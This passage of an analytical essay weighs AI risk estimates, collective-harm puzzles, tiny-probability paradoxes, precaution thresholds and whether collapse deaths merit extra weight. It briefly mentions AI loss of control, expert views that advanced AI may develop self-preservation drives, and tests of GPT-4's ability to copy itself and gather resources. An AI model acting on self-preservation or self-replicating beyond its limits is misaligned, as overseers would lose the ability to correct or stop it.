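Here p is the chance of a catastrophe, q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss if the catastrophe happens, and d is the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. With the experts' 10% for p, the first part of the formula comes to 1% if q is 90%, and 5% if q is 50%. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these numbers. The formula still helps show what the gradual route adds, because the slow erosion of society that Kasirzadeh describes lowers q, and the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe raises d.

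Higher estimates often refer to much milder outcomes. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). A catastrophe meant a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These estimates can't be compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of at most 1% for the same year, because that figure is for an outcome defined by about 800 times as many deaths.

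### Why the estimates differ so much

Wording has a large effect on survey estimates, even when the outcomes are similar. In the 2023 survey, the mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment, although "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, in the first question, but considered a disaster on its own in the second.

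In the survey table, the median estimate is 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction. But the gap between the medians exaggerates how much the answers differed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median was twice as high for the second question even though the share of respondents giving at least 10% was only slightly higher, at 51% compared with 47%.

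Karger and colleagues found that estimates of extinction risk fell almost a millionfold when people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that this has been seen only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1 in the ordinary survey, not 5. That is a fair argument against the idea that people merely rounded up, but many of them may still have had no particular number in mind until the question gave them a scale.

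The answers also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was around 50% before the event, ten times that of the AI researchers, and around 70% about an hour later. The audience for such a book is not typical, and people answering this version of the question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Still, an estimate that can rise 20 percentage points in an evening is not stable. The rise was largest among people who knew little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

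*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind different estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The 111 people who responded, about 10% of those invited, tended to fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. The camps therefore disagree partly about whether the loss-of-control trigger is possible. Someone who thinks an off switch will always work can dismiss that trigger and still worry about pandemics or cyberattacks.

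Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Teaching these ideas may improve the debate, as Field suggests, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme. In the 2023 survey, however, researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

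### What the numbers can support

Unlike the death count in the ECG trial, these estimates are judgements about something that has never happened, so asking more people makes the average opinion more precise but not more accurate. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may be poor forecasters, and superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on questions that were settled within a few years. The estimates can also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups' expectations of AI's impact had risen within nine months.

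The surveys do show that many people who work on AI take extinction seriously, and they make it difficult to call the risk negligible. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, whereas a negligible risk would be something like one in a billion or less. Ignoring the danger would require a reason to think that all of these groups are wrong by a factor of millions.

They are much less useful for finding a break-even risk. The system that prevents 10 million cancer deaths a year breaks even at an annual extinction risk of 1 in 800. If the risk in the 2023 survey is spread evenly over a century and every bad outcome means that everyone dies, the median answer of 5% becomes about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is low enough for the system to be worth having. The mean of the same 1,321 answers is 16.2%, which becomes about 1 in 600 a year and is too high.

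## When do scattered, improbable or unproven harms give a reason to act?

People often dismiss a danger from AI without weighing it against anything. They may think one more user makes no difference, a one-in-a-million chance is not worth worrying about, or nobody has proved the danger exists. Each can be a good reason to do nothing, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Harms too small to notice

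In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a group of "harmless torturers". In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky retells the story with a machine that gives a victim electric shocks. A thousand torturers each turn its dial up one notch. A single notch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but after a thousand notches he is in agony. It seems that every torturer can truthfully say the victim would have suffered just as much without him.

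Parfit applied the same puzzle to doing good. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, which he won't notice. If everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men stay thirsty.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the idea of giving each torturer a thousandth of the blame. Suppose five people save 25 lives together, but four of them could have done it alone. If the credit is divided equally, each person's share is five lives, so the fifth could claim to do more good by staying than by leaving to save somebody else, even though staying achieves nothing.

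Kagan looks at expected harm instead. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but a customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the next one. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The result is the same if the butcher orders 100 at a time, because the larger order balances the lower chance of triggering it. Kagan adds, as a correction, that if 67 people buy chickens that day, none of them makes a difference, since the butcher would have ordered two crates anyway. If 75 people buy them, each one makes a difference, because the butcher would not have ordered the third crate if any one of them had stayed at home. Customers don't know the day's total in advance, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is still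 one chicken.

The torture machine seems a harder case, because no notch triggers anything as definite as an order. Kagan replies that at least one notch must make a difference the victim can feel. Suppose the victim is asked after each notch whether he is in pain. At zero he says no. If he could never tell one setting from the next, he would have to give the same answer every time, even at a thousand. But by then he is in agony, so his answer must have changed at some notch. A torturer who doesn't know which notch changes the answer risks turning that one.

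Nefsky had already answered this argument in 2011. Her objection draws on an old puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Pain may be vague in the same way. The victim's answer has to change at some point, but that could be because he was unsure what to call a borderline feeling rather than because the last notch hurt.

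Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that the settings cannot each be exactly as bad as the one before, because the last would then be exactly as bad as the first, which is absurd. But he admits that this argument has a gap, because two outcomes may be hard to rank without being exactly equal. Someone choosing between two very different careers may find neither better, and a slightly higher salary in one might not change that. If neighbouring settings are similarly hard to rank, no single notch makes things definitely worse. Hedden thinks a plausible theory of how to choose in such cases would still imply that turning the dial is wrong.

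### When one act really makes no difference

Kagan's calculation works only if people know very little about where the trigger is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. One sale could therefore lead to 5,000 extra shirts, but its expected effect would be one shirt only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see the chance is far lower. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food, so one customer's expected effect may be close to zero even when customers together have an enormous effect.

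Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them, and that most people don't know enough to say how close they are to one. Small losses can also matter later, for example if they lead a farmer to decide not to expand. And a harm may outweigh the benefit by so much that even a hundredth of the average effect would make the act wrong. This is a good reply for a shopper who knows almost nothing about the meat trade. It doesn't help with Richard's shirts, and Hedden accepts that a person's evidence can sometimes show that they are nowhere near a threshold.

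Taking part in something harmful, as the torturers do, can make a person answerable for it without showing that they should have acted differently. Nefsky illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, in which two people go on a picnic and one ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it while the other is fetching drinks. The one who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology but has done nothing wrong. Nefsky finds a similar problem with appeals to fairness, because it is hard to see why fairness would require a contribution that could not help. *What Is the Point of Helping?* also mentions a view, held by some philosophers, that such cases are merely unfortunate.

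### A chatbot with 50 million users

Suppose 50 million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and an update makes its answers slightly more reassuring, so that users wait an average of half a day longer to see a doctor. Most have a cold, and the delay doesn't harm them. But if it raises the average user's risk of dying that year by one in a million, the update causes 50 deaths a year that can't be traced to it.

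Kagan's reasoning helps explain why a half-day delay can matter so much. If a village clinic opens once a week, a patient who waits half a day longer has roughly a 1 in 14 chance of missing it and losing a week, and otherwise loses nothing. Budolfson's reply also applies. If almost everyone calls days before the clinic opens, half a day will rarely make them miss it, and the average effect will be smaller than the sum suggests.

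The company that makes the chatbot cannot use the torturers' excuse, because it decides for all 50 million users at once. It is like one person turning the dial a thousand notches, which plainly hurts, even if it may be hard to say whether a single notch does. The company therefore only needs to know the total effect of its update.

An extra 50 deaths would not stand out in a count of all deaths, because if 400,000 of these users die in an ordinary year, chance alone could easily change the total by several hundred. The company could instead give the update to a random half of its users and compare how long the two groups wait to see a doctor. With so many people, even a small difference would be clear. The company could then use medical research on delayed treatment to estimate roughly how many extra deaths the update causes.

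If tiny harms count, so do tiny benefits. Suppose the update also saves each of 50 million users ten minutes a year. That adds up to about 950 years, roughly what 50 people lose if each dies 19 years early. Many people would refuse to let some users die to save others ten minutes. This is a serious objection, but it concerns whether small benefits to many people can ever outweigh a death, and doesn't show that the small effects are unreal.

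The torturers' excuse is more convincing when many organisations each make a small contribution, as when hospitals stop training radiologists because AI reads their scans. Suppose a country has 2,000 hospitals, and the profession could not recover if fewer than 800 still trained people. One more withdrawal is very unlikely to be decisive when 1,900 hospitals still train radiologists, but it may well be when only 810 do. A hospital that considers only its own effect would have little reason to hold back until the damage was nearly done. A health ministry can set a rule for all 2,000 hospitals, so it has a strong reason to act much earlier.

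### Chances too small to count

Some harms would be huge but almost certainly won't happen. Häggström would refuse the taxi driver's 1 in 100 gamble on the opening bridge. But he has no objection to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 risk of a fatal crash, because he takes a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street.

Expected value alone justifies the manoeuvre in the taxi example, so the example doesn't show that people may ignore risks below a certain size. With four people in the car, a risk of 1 in 10^30 is an expected loss of 4 × 10^-30 lives, which matters much less than the five minutes saved. Even if the manoeuvre could kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be far below a billionth of a life.

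Such a rule matters only when the possible loss is large enough to offset its tiny probability. Some of Bostrom's estimates include people who might live in other galaxies or as computer simulations. Häggström notes that with the largest of these estimates, a 1 in 10^30 risk of extinction has an expected loss of trillions of lives. Anyone who took these calculations literally might never leave the house, because even ordinary actions can contribute to catastrophe, as when a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

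The best-known example of the problem is Pascal's mugging. In Kosonen's version (*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, 2022), a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in the "Seventh Dimension". Almost nobody would believe him. But if there is a 1 in 10^15 chance that he is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, far more than the money he asks for. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days.

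Refusing to pay seems like common sense, but it is surprisingly hard to find a rule that explains why. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which sounds like a good trade. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 1,000 trades, the ticket has a 37% chance of working. After 50,000, it promises 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

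Each trade looked better than keeping the previous ticket, yet making all of them was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unwelcome implications. On a reckless theory, the final ticket is worth taking, because a tiny chance of a large enough gain justifies giving up any certain good. On a timid theory, one of the trades along the way is not worth making, although it makes the prize vastly larger and barely changes the risk. On the third kind of theory, each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates the ordinary assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

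Timidity can have strange implications. On one timid view, there is a limit to how much value the world can contain, and saving more lives adds less and less value as the world approaches that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the importance of ending extreme poverty would then depend on whether wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, which seems absurd.

Harms create the same dilemma. A reckless person would let 40,000 people die every year to remove a 1 in 10^30 chance of a large enough catastrophe. A timid person might prefer a risk of catastrophe to a slightly higher risk of a far smaller one.

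*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) treats the paradox as evidence that the method stops working when values become huge, and recommends doing without it there. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, similarly compares the method to classical mechanics, which is reliable at everyday speeds but fails at extremely high ones. Barrett also argues that many of the problems facing people who ignore tiny chances also face people who act on them. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, thinks that reasonable people may differ in the most extreme cases, but must very often rank the options they actually face by expected value, even when the probabilities seem small.

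The choices people face about AI are seldom like the one in Pascal's mugging. A *Summary* of Tarsney's "Against Anti-Fanaticism" explains that people usually make a small change to a risk that already exists. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and a safety measure would lower it to 4.9999%. Calling the measure a Pascal's mugging would be a mistake, because although it has only a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, the danger is not far-fetched and the expected benefit is 8,000 lives.

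### A million risks that nobody counts

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. Kosonen discusses three proposed cutoffs, two from eighteenth-century French thinkers. The last column below shows what each cutoff would let people ignore if a risk just under it threatened all 8 billion people.

| Proposed by | Cutoff | Reason for choosing it | Expected deaths |
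|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying that day, which he ignores | 800,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference in daily risk of death between men aged 47 and 37 | About 55,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Individuals may choose their own cutoff, within reason | 0.000004 |

Buffon and Condorcet based their numbers on one person's risk of death, so they are poor guides to a risk that everyone shares. A man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today is risking one life, while an AI company that ignored the same chance of everyone dying would be risking 8 billion. Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion avoids that problem, but a mugger can still get around it. As Kosonen points out, a chance just above the cutoff can outweigh any certain benefit if the prize is large enough.

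A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. Suppose a machine has a million parts, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and destroying the machine. A person who checks the parts one at a time and ignores every risk of that size will conclude that the machine is safe. If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

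A risk can also be divided by time. An AI system with a 1% chance per year of killing everyone has a chance of about 1 in 36,500 per day. That is below Buffon's cutoff, so a company that decided each morning whether to run the system that day could run it forever without counting the danger.

In a more everyday example from Kosonen, someone at a street party fires a gun into the air, which gives the crowd a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's chance of being hit is negligible, and if that chance is ignored, everyone seems slightly better off. In another of her examples, an asteroid is almost certain to strike the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of succeeding, but together they would almost certainly stop the asteroid. If every operator ignores that tiny chance and doesn't try, to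 avoid a small sacrifice, the asteroid hits.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better kind of cutoff, called tail discounting, although they don't endorse it. It ranks a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends of the list (except to break ties) if their total probability is small enough. A million separate ways for a machine to fail would then count together, because they are all at the bad end of the list. This solves the problem for a single choice, but it doesn't help with the asteroid, where a different person makes each choice.

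Kosonen considers asking each operator what all of them could achieve together, which gives the right answer about the asteroid. But a person's duties then depend on the choices of distant strangers whom they cannot influence. Cutoffs can also lead people into a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept for free. *Against the de minimis principle* rejects cutoffs entirely, arguing that they either require people to ignore things as serious as somebody's certain death or are impossible for ordinary people to apply.

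Even with these flaws, a cutoff usefully saves effort, since nobody can study every possible effect of crossing a street. But the cutoff should apply to the total risk from a practice, such as releasing AI models, not to each step. Official figures for tolerable risk raise the same question of which risks to add together.

For AI as a whole, none of the proposed cutoffs would make much difference, since even the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's cutoff. A cutoff may not free people from worrying about distant generations either. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring very small chances does not undermine the case for giving the far future great weight.

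### Acting before there is proof

An unproven harm may still be quite likely. Nobody has proved that a coin hidden under a cup shows heads, but the chance that it does is 50%. It is therefore useful to ask how likely a harm must be before a precaution is worth its drawbacks.

The break-even sum gives the answer. If a precaution costs C lives in lost benefits and would fully prevent a disaster that has probability p and kills L people, it is worthwhile when

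p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a precaution would result in 1,000 deaths but prevent a disaster that would kill 10 million people. The precaution is justified if the probability of the disaster is above 1,000 divided by 10 million, or 1 in 10,000. At a probability of 1 in 2,000, the expected loss from the disaster is 5,000 lives, five times the number lost to the precaution. If the precaution only halves the risk, the threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000. This rule is more permissive than strong versions of the precautionary principle, which would forbid some gambles whatever the benefit.

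Weak evidence can be enough to justify a precaution against disaster. Suppose experts first put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 100,000, far too low to justify the precaution. A safety test then gives a worrying result that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. This raises the chance to about 1 in 5,000, twice the 1 in 10,000 needed to justify a precaution that works fully. The precaution is now worth taking, even though the danger is still 99.98% likely to be a false alarm.

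People who follow this rule will therefore look foolish most of the time. If they act on 5,000 independent warnings like this one, they give up benefits that would have saved 5 million lives and prevent, on average, one disaster that would have killed 10 million people. But there is a 37% chance that none of the warnings is real, in which case they lose 5 million lives for nothing. Critics would have a point in calling them alarmists, but ignoring the warnings would still be worse on average.

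Decision makers also need to know roughly where p lies, and reassuring phrases can be too vague to show that. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and found it very unlikely, but wrote that the weakness of the evidence made further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, if waiting for better calculations had prolonged the war and led to 100,000 more deaths, the threshold for waiting would have been a chance of about 1 in 23,000. "Very unlikely" could mean a chance well above or well below that.

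The people who approved the test did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not catch fire. Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. The company reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed. Deciding whether a release is justified requires knowing whether "probably" means 90% or 99.999%, and what would happen if the model did have these abilities.

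Britain waited much too long to act on asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that its dust was damaging workers' health. In 1906 a doctor told a government committee about a patient who had died of scarred lungs and had said he was the last survivor of ten people from the same workroom. A government study in 1930 found scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and a year later Britain introduced rules to control dust in factories. It did not completely ban new uses of asbestos until 1999. Diseases caused by asbestos take decades to develop, and they still kill around 5,000 people a year in Britain.

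Under this rule, some precautions are easier to justify than others. Suppose that in 1898, fans and covers to control asbestos dust would have cost as much as saving 10 lives in some other way, and that 1,000 workers' lives were at stake. The rule would have justified these measures if the chance of that harm was at least 1 in 100, and reports of sick workers from an inspector who had visited the factories probably put it above that. A ban would have been harder to justify, because asbestos also protected people from fires. If a ban would have led to 2,000 deaths in fires but might have prevented 100,000 deaths from disease, the chance of harm would have needed to be at least 1 in 50. In 1898 nobody knew that asbestos caused cancer or how many builders would later breathe it in, so an estimate of 100,000 deaths would have been mostly guesswork. By 1930 the harm to factory workers was no longer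 in doubt, and there was already a strong case for replacing asbestos wherever another material would do.

These costs and losses are invented, and choosing asbestos makes the rule look better than it should, because people remember asbestos for the very reason that the early warnings were right. A fair test would include the warnings that came to nothing and the cost of acting on them. Asbestos does show that a cheap precaution can be justified decades before an expensive one, and that proof of a slow harm can take a lifetime. The AI equivalent of a dust fan might be keeping enough staff trained to run a hospital without its software, which would be worth doing at a much lower probability of failure than banning the software.

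### "Might" on both sides

A low bar for action is easy to abuse. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that give an unlikely claim a probability of, say, 1%, offer little new evidence for it, and then multiply by enormous stakes. One example is an argument about the "time of perils", the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Being unable to rule out a claim does not justify giving it a 1% probability. Without evidence, the probability could just as well be one in a million, which would make the expected stakes 10,000 times smaller.

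The criticism applies equally to claims that AI might kill everyone and claims that it might cure cancer. A cure also depends on a chain of events. Companies must build a capable enough system, the system must find treatments, the treatments must work in trials, and patients must be able to get them. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 1 in 16. The 9.5 million lives a year that Amodei hopes AI will save then become about 600,000 on average. That is still a huge benefit, but supporters who start from 9.5 million have skipped the kind of calculation they rightly demand from people who predict catastrophe.

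Anyone who speculates about one outcome can also speculate about its opposite. The mugger might be a magician who punishes anyone greedy enough to pay him. AI might design a pandemic, or it might produce the vaccine that stops one. A pause might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Mentioning only one possibility from each pair can make almost any policy look necessary.

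Both sides can meet the same standard and still end up with different numbers. A 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing 9.5 million deaths amounts to 950 expected lives saved, while the same chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The evidence may also be stronger on one side. Newton has hospital data for the sepsis alarm, while a critic who claims that the alarm could bring down civilisation has none. But we can learn very little from those data about smarter-than-human AI, whose benefits are as untested as its dangers.

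A sceptic could count only effects that have been measured. That would exclude forecasts of extinction and of an end to cancer. It would leave the crashes that Waymo's cars have avoided and the deaths that the ECG alerts have prevented, and neither benefit depends on a more powerful general system.

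## Is a collapse worse than the same number of separate deaths?

The worked example counts a death in a collapse the same as any other death. It therefore treats a 10% chance that everyone in the world dies as equal to a certainty that 10% of people do. Each person's risk is 10% in both cases, and the expected death toll is 800 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, also treats the two alike in an economic model of AI risk, but notes that many people would not. People who think the collapse is worse would give deaths in it extra weight, or a premium. A premium of 10 would count each death in a collapse as ten separate deaths.

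It can matter whether people die together, even when each person's risk is the same. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that the American president and vice president fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. The country needs a survivor who can govern. Yet it seems reasonable for the president to fly with his family. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in 1968 with the example of a family of four who can choose among four planes, one of them defective. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying however they divide themselves. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that they all live, and otherwise nobody is left to grieve. The family may prefer to fly together because they care more about avoiding bereavement than about making sure someone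 survives.

### Why a collapse might be worse

After most disasters, people from unaffected places can help. Suppose a software fault at one hospital kills 10 patients, and ambulances take the rest to nearby hospitals. A thousand such faults at different times would kill 10,000 people. If all thousand hospitals failed on the same day, the ambulances would have nowhere to take patients, and 50 might die at each hospital, or 50,000 in total. The toll would be higher if power and food supplies failed too.

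The sum should include these indirect deaths and count each of the 50,000 deaths once. Adding a premium because the hospitals failed together would count the same harm twice.

Losing the people who could rebuild is a better reason to consider a collapse worse than the same number of separate deaths. If 10% of people died at random over a decade, almost every profession would keep most of its members and could train replacements. A sudden collapse might kill nearly everyone who knows how to restart a power grid or make a particular vaccine. The survivors' descendants could be poorer and sicker for generations, and the death toll wouldn't include that harm.

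Extinction ends any chance of rebuilding. Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. They would be right if only deaths counted, because with today's population the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and killing everyone adds 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% could prevent almost all of human history.

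People can accept this argument without wanting as many happy lives as possible. Parfit notes that it also appeals to those who care most about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements would probably still lie ahead. For them, a permanent collapse with some survivors might be almost as bad as extinction. Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. If they never could, that war would have destroyed most of what he wanted to protect.

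Defenders of the person-affecting view will reply that people who never exist lose nothing. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) considers a strict version of this view, on which an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody. He tests it with a case in which Clare can either conceive a child now who will die of a disease at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, but conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would be well worth living.

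Clare's case is a strong objection to the strict view, but it doesn't settle whether extinction should count for more than the deaths it involves. She has one child either way, so we can agree that she should wait without agreeing that it is better for more people to exist. Parfit admitted that choices affecting how many people exist raise the hardest questions, but he was confident that ending human history would probably be far worse than continuing it.

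### The case for counting every death the same

Standard cost-benefit analysis puts the same sum of money on every expected death, so it has no premium for deaths in a collapse. The best defence of this practice is that some people would die because of a premium. If a government counted one death in a collapse as ten separate deaths, it would let nine people die in separate accidents to avoid one expected death in a collapse. Each of those nine people loses as much as the person who would have died in the collapse.

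Schelling's argument about the family could even support giving less weight to deaths that happen together. If 10% of people die, 7.2 billion survive and many of them grieve, but after extinction nobody is left to grieve. As Rheinberger and Treich explain, a planner who dislikes unequal outcomes would prefer everyone to share the same fate. A planner with no other concern would choose a 10% chance of extinction over the certain death of 10% of people. Few people would accept that conclusion, so equal outcomes can hardly be all that matters.

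A premium can also make it harder to share risk fairly. Ralph Keeney proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) for independent risks, where one person's death doesn't change the chance of another's. Suppose one worker can do a whole job at a 20% risk of death, or two workers can each do half at a 10% risk.

| How they divide the job | Risk to each worker | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
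|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does all of it | 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each does half, separately | 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| They toss a coin, and the loser does all of it | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each does half, in the same vehicle | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in every row. Splitting the job is fairer than giving it all to one worker, but it creates a 1% chance that both die, which is the conflict Keeney found.

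*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that the conflict can disappear when risks are not independent. In the table, the coin toss gives both workers the same risk with no chance that both die. Sharing a vehicle is equally fair but makes a double death ten times as likely as when they work separately.

AI can have the same effect as the shared vehicle. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that evens out differences in driving skill but has a bug that could make it fail in every car on the same day. If every hospital used the same excellent diagnostic model, patients in poor and rich districts would get equally good diagnoses, but a single fault could harm them all. Using several equally good models, built separately, would be just as fair and would make a simultaneous failure less likely. Keeney's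 result is therefore more a reason to apply a premium carefully than a reason to reject one.

Another objection is that a premium can make the value of a safety measure depend on people it doesn't affect. If each extra death is worse when more people are already dying, whether a Norwegian factory should install an alarm could depend on the death toll of an earthquake in Peru. That seems odd for ordinary accidents, but less odd for a collapse, where the survival of people elsewhere determines who can help and rebuild.

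### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The table gives the share who chose the second difference, which means they found extinction uniquely bad.

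| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose top cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

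Each participant saw only one version. Parfit had guessed correctly, since fewer than a quarter of the British and American public found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. Schubert and colleagues think one reason is that people concentrate on the victims, which would explain why the answers changed when the victims were zebras. Sterilisation had a similar effect in Britain, but the smaller difference in America could be due to chance. They also think people forget the long term unless reminded of it.

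But the reminder also told people that survivors might recover, which the basic version left open. A person who assumed that the remaining 20% could never rebuild had a sensible reason not to find extinction uniquely bad. None of the five versions presented the opposite argument, that nobody would be left to miss the lost future, so we don't know what people would think after hearing both sides.

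Surveys about smaller accidents mostly find no support for treating deaths as worse when they happen together. In one that Rheinberger and Treich review, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a reply to Keeney, reports an exception. Most people preferred one certain death in a group to a small independent risk for every member, which might kill several. But when other researchers repeated the test, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risk.

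Such surveys are a poor guide to collapse, because most of them concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger found that people judged an accident with ten times as many deaths to be only about seven times as bad. If this pattern held up to 8 billion deaths, each death in an extinction would count for about a fortieth of a death in a car crash, which hardly anyone would defend.

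Newer surveys ask about extinction directly, but the answers are unstable. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that 185 Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, but thought the chance would have to be 30% (also a median) for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. Among 143 Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. Another 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight public issues on average, behind healthcare and poverty but ahead of car crashes.

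In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This group then said the chance of extinction would have to be 9.5% for it to become the highest priority, whereas the others said 20%. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it with issues such as healthcare and education. A government could not use answers like these to determine how much more weight to give a collapse than the same number of separate deaths.

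### What a premium does to the break-even risk

With a premium of k, the system that saves 40,000 lives a year breaks even when

p × 8,000,000,000 × k = 40,000

The last two columns below show what happens if its actual risk of killing everyone is 1 in a million a year.

| Premium | Break-even risk per year | Weighted expected loss | Lives saved minus weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 5 in a million | 8,000 | +32,000 |
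| 10 | 5 in 10 million | 80,000 | −40,000 |
| 100 | 5 in 100 million | 800,000 | −760,000 |

A premium of 10 is enough to turn this system from a clear benefit into a clear loss. It does the same to the system that prevents 10 million cancer deaths a year, if the annual risk is about 1 in 2,000, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The premium lowers that system's break-even risk from 1 in 800 to 1 in 8,000.

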